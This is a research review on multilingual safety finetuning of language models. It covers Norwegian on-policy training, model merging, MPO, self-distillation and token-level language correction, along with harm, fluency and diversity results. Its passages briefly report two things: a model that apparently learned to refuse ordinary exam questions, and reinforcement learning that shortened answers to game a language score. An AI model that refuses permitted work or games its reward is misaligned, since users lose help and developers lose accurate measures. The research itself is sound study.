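In each step, the model receives 128 Norwegian prompts and writes eight answers to each. A second model, the judge, reads the answers and gives each a score r from 1 to 10. The judge can also see an English reference answer written by a person. The training program then compares every answer with the others to the same prompt:

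advantage = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and barely changes the other two. A KL penalty also discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

The prompts are machine-translated, but the model never trains on translated answers. For comparison, Samuel and colleagues trained another copy of the model with ordinary SFT on the same dataset, with the answers translated into Norwegian. They also compared it with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of Nemo, as an example of standard multilingual finetuning.

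### What native speakers preferred

Five native speakers compared the three models' answers to 100 prompts, judging only fluency, not correctness. Each spent 15 to 20 hours on the 300 pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model in each row beat the model in each column, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Against on-policy | Against translated SFT | Against Mistral Nemo |
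|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| SFT on translated answers | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, instruction-tuned | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

The on-policy model won roughly half of its comparisons with the SFT model, tied about a third and lost about one in six. Both wrote good Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to occasional traces of English in the SFT model's answers.

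One SFT answer about the Eurovision Song Contest opens with "Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest …" (first held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is …). This opening is normal in English but sounds almost ungrammatical in Norwegian. Another answer contains "på en natt i mai", a literal translation of "on a night in May", where Norwegian needs no preposition. Both sentences would pass a test of language consistency because every word is Norwegian.

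Mistral Nemo's poor result is harder to interpret. The model shares an ancestor with the other two but lacks NorMistral's further Norwegian pretraining, so we can't attribute the result to multilingual finetuning alone. One of its sample answers was also in Danish, but the prompt could be read as either Danish or Norwegian.

The comparison between the on-policy and SFT models is better controlled, because both began as the same model and used the same prompts. But the SFT answers were translations, so the result shows only that on-policy training beats SFT on translated answers. It might not beat SFT on answers written by Norwegians. The method was developed because most languages lack a large set of answers written by native speakers.

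### Why the judge doesn't have to write well

In the main experiment, the judge was Mistral Nemo, the model whose Norwegian the native speakers liked least. This didn't hurt the on-policy model, because the judge only scored answers and its own clumsy Norwegian was never used as training data. A judge has to understand an answer well enough to assess it, which is easier than writing a good one.

Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges. They measured fluency with an automatic scorer trained on corrected essays by language learners and on sentences translated into English and back. When the native speakers agreed on the better of two answers, the scorer's choice matched theirs 85.5% of the time. The table gives the results for five of the judges, on a scale from 0 to 100.

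| Judge | Fluency of the judge | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The trained models were almost equally fluent, even though the judges' own fluency varied enormously. The correlation between the two across all eight judges was 0.067. All eight judges understood Norwegian, however, answering at least 86% of questions correctly on a reading test. A judge that couldn't understand the text would presumably give scores too random to be useful.

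Work on forgetting supports the same explanation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its other abilities. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can only reinforce answers the model already has some chance of writing, and it tends to find a solution close to where the model started. SFT moves the model towards whatever text the dataset contains.

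Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its training labels were the correct ones closest to the model's existing behaviour. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training examples are from what the model would have produced anyway, rather than on SFT itself.

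*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own data rather than to other features of reinforcement learning. Under SFT, training on answers generated once from the original model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new answers for every pass through the data reduced it substantially. This should take less compute than sampling at every step. Neither study measured fluency, so the Norwegian experiment is the more direct evidence.

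The native speakers' ratings don't show how on-policy training affects output diversity, because the raters saw only one answer per prompt from each model. If the on-policy model had given nearly the same answer each time it received a prompt, they would not have noticed. On-policy training could reduce diversity because it makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, and Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made English summaries much less varied.

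### Answering in English without forgetting Norwegian

As a side effect of the short round of English SFT, the model replied in English when asked in Norwegian to describe Eurovision. After 25 steps of on-policy training it answered more reliably in Norwegian, and after 50 steps it always did. The judge's instructions limited English answers to 2 points out of 10, so Norwegian ones had a clear advantage.

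This is good evidence that the English examples had changed which language the model answered in without destroying its ability to write Norwegian. The only Norwegian answers used in the recovery were the model's own, so its fluency must have come from earlier training. The same may be true of other models that start answering in English after English-only training, though this one was trained on an unusual amount of Norwegian and only 1,000 English examples.

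More English training seemed to hurt fluency a little more. The final score fell from 94.2 to 92.8 when the first stage made four passes through the English data instead of one. With a translated version of the same data, it was 91.0. Samuel and colleagues take this as evidence that even a small amount of translated text is harmful. The differences are small, though, and a gap of a point or two may be noise, since Mistral Nemo's own score is 65.3 in one part of the paper and 67.0 in another.

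The effect of translation quality is much clearer. Samuel and colleagues translated the SFT data with five systems and trained a model on each version. Fluency ranged from 85.7 with Tower-Plus, the largest system, to 68.2 with the smallest.

### When translated answers help

Training on translated answers made Qwen more fluent in Hausa but NorMistral less fluent in Norwegian, because the two models differed in how fluent they already were. Qwen's Hausa was mostly incoherent, so even uncorrected output from Google Translate was better. NorMistral already wrote better Norwegian than the translation systems it was trained to imitate.

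On-policy training preserves fluency that a model already has, but Samuel and colleagues point out that a model can't suddenly acquire fluency this way, at least when the reward doesn't measure it. If all eight of a model's answers to a Hausa prompt are incoherent, the highest-scoring one is still incoherent. Such a model would first need more pretraining on Hausa text.

Refusals could pose a similar problem. If a model never declines dangerous requests, the judge has no refusals to reward, so a developer might need some SFT to introduce them. The Norwegian study didn't test this, and it is still unknown whether on-policy safety training would keep a model's Norwegian equally fluent.

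## Trials of methods meant to reduce harm without losing quality

Several training methods have made models much less likely to give harmful answers in languages they handle less well, while barely lowering their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Such tests can reveal severe damage, but they can miss worse writing or a change of language, as with the Czech answers in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Most trials do not measure fluency or diversity separately, so the evidence that these methods preserve quality is incomplete.

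### Mixing safety data with general data

The simplest remedy is to add ordinary instructions to the safety data, so that training also rewards good answers to harmless requests. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested this in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They started from a version of Aya 23 8B without safety training and trained separate copies on general data, safety data, and a mix with about 15% safety data.

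Merging, another method tested, combines the parameters of separately trained models. In linear merging, each new parameter is a weighted average, so values of 0.2 in the safety model and 0.6 in the general model become 0.4 with equal weights. SLERP moves between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES keeps only the largest changes from the original model and discards those that conflict in direction with the majority. DARE-TIES drops some of the changes at random before applying TIES.

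GPT-4 classified answers as harmful or not. It also compared each new model's answers to 200 ordinary prompts per language with the original model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the new model's answer.

| Model | SFT: change in harmful answers (%) | SFT: win rate (%) | DPO: change in harmful answers (%) | DPO: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4 | 70.0 | −39.2 | 70.7 |
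| 15% safety data | −56.6 | 67.4 | −54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | −64.4 | 64.8 | −68.2 | 75.0 |
| Merged, linear | −49.1 | 76.0 | −48.6 | 75.0 |
| Merged, SLERP | −58.2 | 72.6 | −57.8 | 78.0 |
| Merged, TIES | −45.2 | 74.9 | −65.1 | 63.6 |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | −56.1 | 70.0 | −55.9 | 78.5 |

More safety data reduced harm but lowered the win rate in supervised finetuning. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it reduced harm and raised the win rate, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

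According to the paper's abstract, merging improved general performance by up to 8% and safety by up to 10%, but these gains come from different models. TIES after DPO produced the largest safety gain but lowered the win rate by 7.4 points. SLERP is better evidence for merging because it beat the 15% mix on both measures after both kinds of training. However, DPO on safety data alone reduced harm more than any merged model did, and its win rate was only 3 points below SLERP's. The researchers searched for the best blend for each type of merge but tried only three data mixes, which may have favoured merging.

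The benefit varied by language. After supervised finetuning, merging with SLERP reduced harmful answers in Hindi by 65%, compared with 47% for training on the data mix. In English, the mix did slightly better (69% against 64%). Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the six languages and merged them. The merged model improved on the multilingual mix by up to 6.6% in safety and 3.8% in general performance. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked even better, which suggests that the languages interfered with one another.

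The win rate is more informative than a multiple-choice score because it is based on GPT-4's comparisons of whole answers. But each preference combines correctness, helpfulness and style, so a more helpful answer could win despite awkward Hindi. The study has no separate measure of fluency or diversity.

### Copying the safety preference of English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the observation that a well-trained model prefers safe answers much more strongly in English than in weaker languages. They measure this preference with the reward gap:

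gap = (ln π(safe answer | x)) / n_safe − (ln π(unsafe answer | x)) / n_unsafe

Here n is the number of tokens in each answer. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was about five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two were almost equally probable.

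MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the model to reproduce the English gap in other languages:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)² + (change in English hidden states)²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The second term limits changes to the model's internal representation of English prompts.

Suppose β is 1 and the gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Swahili. The first term of MPO's loss is then 2.25. It falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.6 and rises again if the gap grows further. DPO has no such stopping point, so MPO should be less prone to making unsafe answers less and less likely indefinitely. But the gap is still a difference, so both answers can become less likely together, whereas KTO and its variant KTO-S score each answer separately. Neither term of MPO's loss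 directly rewards fluent Swahili.

The training data were 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, 700 pairs in all. One of the tests was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests translated into several languages. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it is a meaningful refusal, whereas the Hausa study also counted gibberish as safe. Their failure rates below are therefore the share of harmful requests that received a harmful, incoherent or irrelevant answer.

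MPO reduced the average failure rate of Llama 3.1 from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO on the same pairs. In Swahili, it reduced the rate from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO made almost no difference. Gemma 2 9B was safer to begin with, and its average fell from 11.0% to 6.8%.

The researchers checked quality with a knowledge test, a mathematics test (MGSM) and MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. In the six non-English languages, Llama 3.1's knowledge score fell from 45.4% to 44.7% and its mathematics score rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. MT-Bench is the most relevant of the three because the model has to write. The next table gives Llama 3.1's MT-Bench results, including those for versions of MPO with one part changed. The last column is an average calculated from the paper's scores for each language.

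| Version | Failure rate on MultiJail (%) | MT-Bench, English | MT-Bench, six other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 7.31 | 4.81 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 7.25 | 4.92 |
| Without the limit on English changes | 4.9 | 7.19 | 4.47 |
| KL penalty in place of that limit | 42.1 | 7.41 | 4.97 |
| Without the length correction | 45.1 | 7.41 | 5.07 |

MPO improved on the original model in both safety and multilingual quality. But among the four trained versions, the safer a version was, the lower its grades in languages other than English. Removing the limit on changes to the English representations hurt Japanese and Bengali much more than English, so the limit seems to protect other languages too, presumably because they share parameters with English.

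Incoherent writing would probably lower an MT-Bench grade, but a small loss of fluency might not. The main results include no separate measure of fluency, diversity or output language.

### Training without written answers

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer in every training language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method called MSD that needs only harmful requests and their translations.

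MSD uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives a request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the same request with its English translation and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. In the on-policy version, the student writes an answer, and at every token the training program compares the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the next token and adjusts the student to match the teacher. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer instead.

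Some tokens count more than others. The weight of each token is:

weight = (teacher's certainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's likeliest token)

The certainty is close to 1 if the teacher strongly favours one token and 0 if its 32 most likely tokens are equally probable. For example, if the teacher's certainty about the first word of a refusal is 0.9, the weight is 0.855 when the student gives that word a probability of 5% and 0.045 when the student gives it 95%. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the teacher's certainty is high and the student's prediction differs from the teacher's.

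Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. They also retrained several older methods, including MPO, on GPT-4o's answers to the same requests. The table shows average failure rates on MultiJail and scores on MGSM and MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: failures (%) | MMMLU (%) | MGSM (%) | Qwen3 8B: failures (%) | MMMLU (%) | MGSM (%) |
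|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 21.7 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| SFT | 8.5 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 41.5 | 53.1 | 19.5 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| MSD, on-policy | 2.0 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 10.0 | 66.8 | 74.0 |

MSD made Llama 3 much safer without lowering either score. In Javanese, which was not in the training data, the failure rate fell from 39.4% to 5.1%.

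MPO looks weaker here than in its original study. It preserved Llama 3's knowledge but left more failures on MultiJail than SFT or DPO. In Bengali, one of the training languages, the failure rate rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. But MPO had the lowest failure rate of the older methods on a second set of harmful requests.

Knowledge tests can detect severe damage. After SFT, Llama 3 scored 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to choose an option. Perhaps it had learned to refuse exam questions, since the fine-tuning data contained only harmful requests.

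Large gains in these scores also call for some caution. Qwen3's MGSM score rose by 9 points after MSD, but the original model solved only 51.6% of the primary-school-level English problems. Such a model should do better, so its answers may have been cut off or hard for the scoring program to read. If so, training corrected the form of the answers more than it improved the mathematics.

### Safe reasoning followed by broken Swahili

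The MSD study's clearest evidence about fluency is in its failures. After on-policy training, Qwen3 still failed on 67.6% of harmful requests in Swahili. Of its answers, 61.0% were incoherent or irrelevant and 6.7% were unsafe. In one example, the original model repeated the same few Swahili words dozens of times. After MSD, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer made no sense.

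MSD can therefore transfer the decision to refuse without giving the model enough Swahili to express it. On-policy training in Norwegian had a similar limit, since it preserved fluency the model already had. Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible for the other models and languages, except for Swahili in an older Qwen model. This rules out widespread gibberish in answers to harmful requests, but not stiff or unidiomatic writing. Five people checked 1,956 answers for safety, but they read English machine translations, so they could not judge the original wording.

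Details of the method also affected how well Llama 3 kept its general ability. When the teacher received the English translation but no instruction to reason in English, Llama 3's score fell to 30.3% on MMMLU and 16.0% on MGSM. When the teacher received a ready-made refusal instead, MMMLU fell to 18.6%. Qwen3's scores hardly changed in either case, so the damage a method does may depend on the model.

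MSD could also reduce diversity, because it matches the student to the teacher with reverse KL divergence. Forward KL might preserve more variety, but it gave Qwen3 a failure rate of 12.8%, compared with 10.0% for reverse KL. The researchers did not compare how varied the answers were. They mention testing for refusals of harmless requests but report no false refusal rates.

### Aligning representations and changing fewer parameters

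A related method by Bu and others (2026) adds a multilingual consistency loss to ordinary safety training. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it makes the model's internal representations of the same request in different languages point in the same direction. One training step can then improve safety in several languages without example answers in each, although Qin and colleagues point out that the method still uses English answers. Lemofouet and colleagues report better transfer between languages but give no harm rates or measures of writing quality. If the loss pulls representations of other languages towards English, it could plausibly encourage English output, so it would be important to check that the model still answers in the language of the request.

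Lemofouet and colleagues describe a later method related to merging, by Shin and Hwang (2026), that changes only part of a model. It identifies the layers most important for safety in one model and transplants them into a model specialised in a low-resource language. The method improved safety on MultiJail and preserved scores in knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics, but these tests do not measure how well the model writes.

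Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, finetune less than 1% of the parameters. They look for neurons that contribute to refusals, and for links between neurons in neighbouring layers that become active together on harmful requests. They then train only the parameters involved in these "safety pathways", using English refusals and their translations.

In Llama 3.1 8B, training the selected pathways reduced the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%. Training an equal number of randomly chosen pathways reduced it to 9.0%, and ordinary adapters to 5.9%, so choosing the right neurons made only a modest difference. It mattered much more in Qwen3, where the rate fell from 28.1% to 8.3% with the selected pathways but only to 26.9% with random ones. Llama 3.1's score went from 51.9% to 51.4% on MMMLU and from 40.7% to 40.9% on MGSM, the only quality measures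 in the main results.

### Repairing the switch to another language

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) targets wrong-language output with a method called token-level policy optimization. The model answers a prompt, and the method finds the first token in the wrong language. It then checks whether each of the 16 most likely tokens at that position would lead to a wrong-language word. Training makes the unwanted tokens less likely and the others more likely, and the loss excludes the rest of the answer.

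The size and direction of each push, the advantage A, depends on the token's probability p and its reward R, which is higher for the right language:

A = p × (R − μ) / Z

μ is the probability-weighted average reward, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose the candidates in a Korean answer are two Korean tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and a Ukrainian token with a probability of 0.5. Their advantages are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5.

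Choo and colleagues designed this formula to preserve the relative probabilities of the acceptable tokens, but it seems to favour the more likely one. If one large training step added the advantages directly to the tokens' scores, the ratio between the two Korean tokens would rise from 4 to about 5.4. This resembles the squeezing effect in DPO, but here it applies directly only where the model made an error. The researchers did not measure diversity, so it is unclear whether the effect matters in practice.

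Researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The table shows the share of answers with no words in the wrong language and the average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. English words are often legitimate in technical answers, so the researchers ran the experiment once with English allowed and once with English counted as an error.

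| Method | English allowed: correct language (%) | Accuracy (%) | English an error: correct language (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English was allowed, TLPO corrected most of the errors with almost no loss of accuracy. The stricter setting, which did not allow English, is more relevant to models that fall back on English after safety training. TLPO still did best in that setting, but it lost 2 points of accuracy, and more than a fifth of its answers still contained words in the wrong language.

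When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward whole answers that contained no wrong-language words, the answers became steadily shorter. A shorter answer has fewer opportunities for error, so a model can improve its language score by writing less.

The test identifies foreign words by their characters, so using TLPO in German or Slovak would require a different detector.

Choo and colleagues did not test TLPO as a safety method, and they warn that it could preserve or amplify toxic patterns. A developer could apply it after detoxification to restore the user's language, but would need to measure toxicity again, because if some of the apparent reduction in harm came from the model switching to English, restoring German or Hindi could bring some of the harm back.

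### What the trials measured

The table lists the measures in each study's main results. It includes balanced multilingual data and on-policy training for comparison, because the studies of both measured fluency. A dash means that the review by Lemofouet and colleagues gives no details.

| Method | Languages | Harm measure | Fluency measured? | Diversity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing and model merging | English and five others | Change in harmful answers | No, only overall preference | No |
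| MPO | English and six others | Harmful or invalid answers | No, only MT-Bench grades | No |
| MSD | English and nine others | Harmful or invalid answers | No | No |
| Consistency loss | Several | – | – | – |
| Safety pathways | English and nine others | Harmful answers | No | No |
| TLPO | Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Japanese | None | No, only wrong-language words | No |
| Balanced multilingual data | Twelve European languages | Harmful answers | Yes, by a judge model | No |
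| On-policy training | Norwegian | None | Yes, by native speakers | No |

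## What released models show

Developers train a released model in several stages and usually publish only the final version, or the first and the last. Meta, for example, pretrained Llama 3, then applied supervised finetuning, rejection sampling (training on the best of several generated answers), reinforcement learning and DPO. Any of these stages can teach a model to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so comparing released models can't separate the effect of safety finetuning from that of other training. But it can show whether problems found in experiments also occur in models people use.

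### Five models before and after instruction tuning

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested the base (pretrained only) and instruction-tuned versions of five models. The table shows averages over languages other than English, with the base model's score first.

| Model | Toxicity | Language consistency (%) | Perplexity | New-word share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.555 → 0.398 | 83.1 → 54.4 | 30.2 → 58.0 | 15.4 → 51.4 |
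| Gemma 2 9B | 0.597 → 0.481 | 80.9 → 82.7 | 31.9 → 65.5 | 18.8 → 60.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.579 → 0.488 | 58.7 → 15.1 | 27.9 → 43.1 | 19.9 → 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.517 → 0.539 | 39.7 → 80.8 | 30.4 → 29.2 | 17.5 → 30.5 |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 0.483 → 0.471 | 18.4 → 30.5 | 21.7 → 27.4 | 12.1 → 32.4 |

Toxicity fell in four of the five models and rose slightly in Llama 3.1. In English, it fell in all five. Average stereotype scores on CrowS-Pairs changed little, by at most 2.3 points.

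Changes in output language may have distorted the toxicity scores. Each prompt's score is the maximum over the continuations in the prompt's language, so it tends to be lower when fewer continuations count. If the models switched language as often after toxic prompts as after neutral ones, about 15 of the 25 continuations per prompt would count for the base Llama 3 and only 4 for the instruction-tuned version, so part of Llama 3's improvement may not be real. For Llama 3.1, the number would rise from about 10 to about 20, which could explain why its toxicity seemed to increase. The researchers recalculated toxicity using all continuations, but only for the models they later finetuned, which did not include Llama 3.

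Gemma 2 9B's toxicity fell by 0.116 while its language consistency rose slightly, so a released model can become much less toxic without switching language more often.

### Why language consistency moved both ways

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the most useful pair to compare because both come from Meta and have the same number of parameters. After instruction tuning, Llama 3 stayed in the language of the prompt 15.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Llama 3.1. One known difference is that Meta tuned Llama 3.1 to follow instructions in eight languages.

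Six of those eight are among the nineteen non-English languages in the test. Even if Llama 3.1 scored 100% in all six, it must have averaged at least 72% in the other thirteen, where the base model can't have averaged more than 58%. Instruction tuning therefore improved language consistency even in languages that Meta had not targeted. Meta also used more multilingual text to pretrain Llama 3.1, but its base version was less consistent than Llama 3's, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference.

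Model size may matter too. Consistency dropped by almost 29 points in the smaller Gemma model but did not drop in the larger one. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model switched language far more than the 70-billion-parameter one.

These percentages don't directly measure how well a model knows a language. The base models copied much of the prompt, and a copied Dutch sentence passes the test for Dutch. A base model that knows Dutch may also fail, because it has only learned to continue web text, and websites for language learners often print a sentence followed by its translation. An instruction-tuned model might treat a lone Dutch sentence as something to translate or explain in English. Llama 3's drop to 15.1% is alarming, but it doesn't prove that the model has forgotten Dutch, or even that it would answer a Dutch question in English.

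The opposite movements show that finetuning does not always push models into English. The languages in the instruction data seem to have a large influence, at least in the two Llama models.

### Less copying and higher perplexity

After instruction tuning, Gemma 2 9B's perplexity doubled and its share of new words more than tripled. Both changes probably occurred because the model copied less of the prompt, not because it became less fluent and more diverse.

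The English results support this. Gemma 2 9B's perplexity rose from 29 to 78, and its new-word share rose from 19.7% to 56.6%. Damage specific to other languages would not cause the same change in English, the model's strongest language.

Mistral provides another check because, according to Neplenbroek and colleagues, it has no moderation mechanisms. Its toxicity hardly changed, but its perplexity and new-word share both rose. Ordinary instruction tuning can apparently raise both without much safety training, so we cannot assume that making released chat models safer is what raised their perplexity.

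Comparing Cohere's Aya 23 and Aya Expanse comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. Both models cover the same 23 languages, but Cohere added multilingual safety tuning to Aya Expanse, the newer one. Its toxicity outside English is 13% lower than Aya 23's (0.472 against 0.541), and its language consistency is slightly higher (75.3% against 72.3%). However, Cohere also added multilingual preference training, model merging and a new way of selecting training data, any of which could have contributed to these improvements. Aya Expanse also has higher perplexity, which could again come from less copying.

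### Fifty answers to the same question

New-word share can rise even if a model gives everyone the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended English prompts, based on real chatbot requests, and compared the answers using embeddings. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt that they report in detail, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

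Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Making sampling more random helped only a little. With a temperature of 2.0 and a method designed to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7. But the study's random pairs don't show how similar people's answers to one prompt would be. If most people also compare time to a river, some of the similarity comes from the prompt.

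### Thirteen languages and a human comparison

Davey and colleagues extended the test to thirteen languages and added answers written by people. They used 30 prompts per language from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, choosing only prompts that at least three people had answered. The 23 open-weight models ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Each answered every prompt 50 times, for a total of 448,500 answers.

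The next table compares how similar one model's answers are to each other, on average, with how similar different people's answers are to each other. The first three rows use different embedding models, and the last two count shared four-character sequences.

| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
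| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Character sequences, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, and longer texts tend to share more sequences. Cutting every answer to 500 characters made little difference, so length doesn't explain the result.

Comparing one model with several people is a little unfair, because no single person was asked the same question 50 times. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many people now consult the same model where they would once have asked different people. They also compared different models with different people. The average similarity between models was 0.750, still well above the 0.657 between people. A user who wants variety therefore gains something by switching models, but less than by asking another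 person.

With the OpenAI embeddings, answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people, and the gap in similarity ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. Answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. Basque is the only low-resource language in the study, and ten of the thirteen languages are European. The prompts also differ between languages, so some of the variation may come from their topics.

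For five of the Qwen models, the comparison included the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Those scores therefore don't reflect only the text a user would read. But the gap was positive for all 23 models, so including the reasoning can't account for the main finding.

### Why better models look less diverse

Davey and colleagues also examined why the size of the gap varies. They measured competence by having 21 of the models translate 1,012 English sentences into each of the other twelve languages. A program scored each translation by its overlap with a reference translation. They then used regression to predict the gap from competence, the amount of Wikipedia text in the language, the number of tokens the model needed, and the complexity of the language's word forms.

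Only competence predicted the gap reliably. A one-standard-deviation increase in competence was associated with a gap about 0.04 wider, a fifth of the average gap. The better a model translates into a language, the more alike its answers in that language tend to be.

Among models writing in the same language, such as Polish, those that translate into it better are likely to give more uniform answers. This link disappears when the results are averaged by language (correlation 0.06), so it doesn't mean that text is most uniform in the languages models handle best.

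Part of the link may exist because the smallest models write incoherent text, which looks diverse. The link remained after the researchers removed cases in which fewer than 80% of answers were in the right language, but incoherent Japanese still counts as Japanese. The share of answers in the right language was also almost unrelated to competence (correlation 0.15), so the filter probably left in a lot of bad writing. Having native speakers rate a sample for coherence would be a better test.

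Models that stayed in the right language more often also had wider gaps, even after the researchers accounted for competence. This matters for studies of English safety training because switching languages could make a model seem more diverse. For example, if a model answers one Polish prompt 25 times in Polish and 25 times in English, the mix of languages could lower the average similarity between its answers.

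All 23 models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether finetuning caused the uniformity. Davey and colleagues suggest that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models are more varied because their developers did less preference and safety training. This explanation fits the theories of diversity loss and Wang and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in English. But these models also differ in their pretraining data. Repeating the test with the base versions would help, although base models often fail to answer the question.

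### Is an English refusal a success?

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rarely gives harmful answers in many languages, but it also rarely refuses in those languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested it on the same harmful requests as the finetuned Llama models, in twelve European languages. At most 2% of its answers were harmful in each language. The model almost always replied with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only 0.95% of its answers to German requests were in German. Czech had the highest share of answers in the language of the request, apart from English, at 23.6%.

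Whether this is a good result depends heavily on the measure. The table compares three released models on Latvian requests. The paper reports harm and language separately, so the last column is a range calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Answers in Latvian (%) | Harmless answers in Latvian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6 | 99.9 | 65 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 98.1 | 84–86 |
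| gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 | 13.4 | 12–13 |

By harmful answers alone, gpt-oss-20b is easily the best of the three. If an answer must also be in Latvian, it comes last.

An English refusal should count as a success against misuse. It withholds bomb instructions from someone who asks for them, and most people would probably prefer that to Llama's fluent instructions in Latvian. An English refusal is less satisfactory when the user needs help. The dataset includes requests about suicide and self-harm, and a person in distress who doesn't read English would get no explanation or suggestion of where to find help. Users who don't read English would also get no explanation when the model declines a harmless request by mistake.

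The English refusals are also not good evidence that gpt-oss-20b writes poor Czech. Since at most 1.5% of its answers to Czech requests were harmful, at least 22% of the requests got a harmless answer in Czech. The fixed refusal looks more like a pattern learned in training than a sign of weak Czech, and a developer could probably change it by training the model on a modest number of refusals in other languages. The two rates should be published together, as the paper recommends, because a single safety score would hide the problem.

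### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a system card or model card. Several recent cards include safety results in languages other than English.

According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with little difference between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It wrongly declined 0.06% of harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. All seven languages have many millions of speakers and plenty of text online, so these results are little evidence of how the model performs in Hausa or Latvian.

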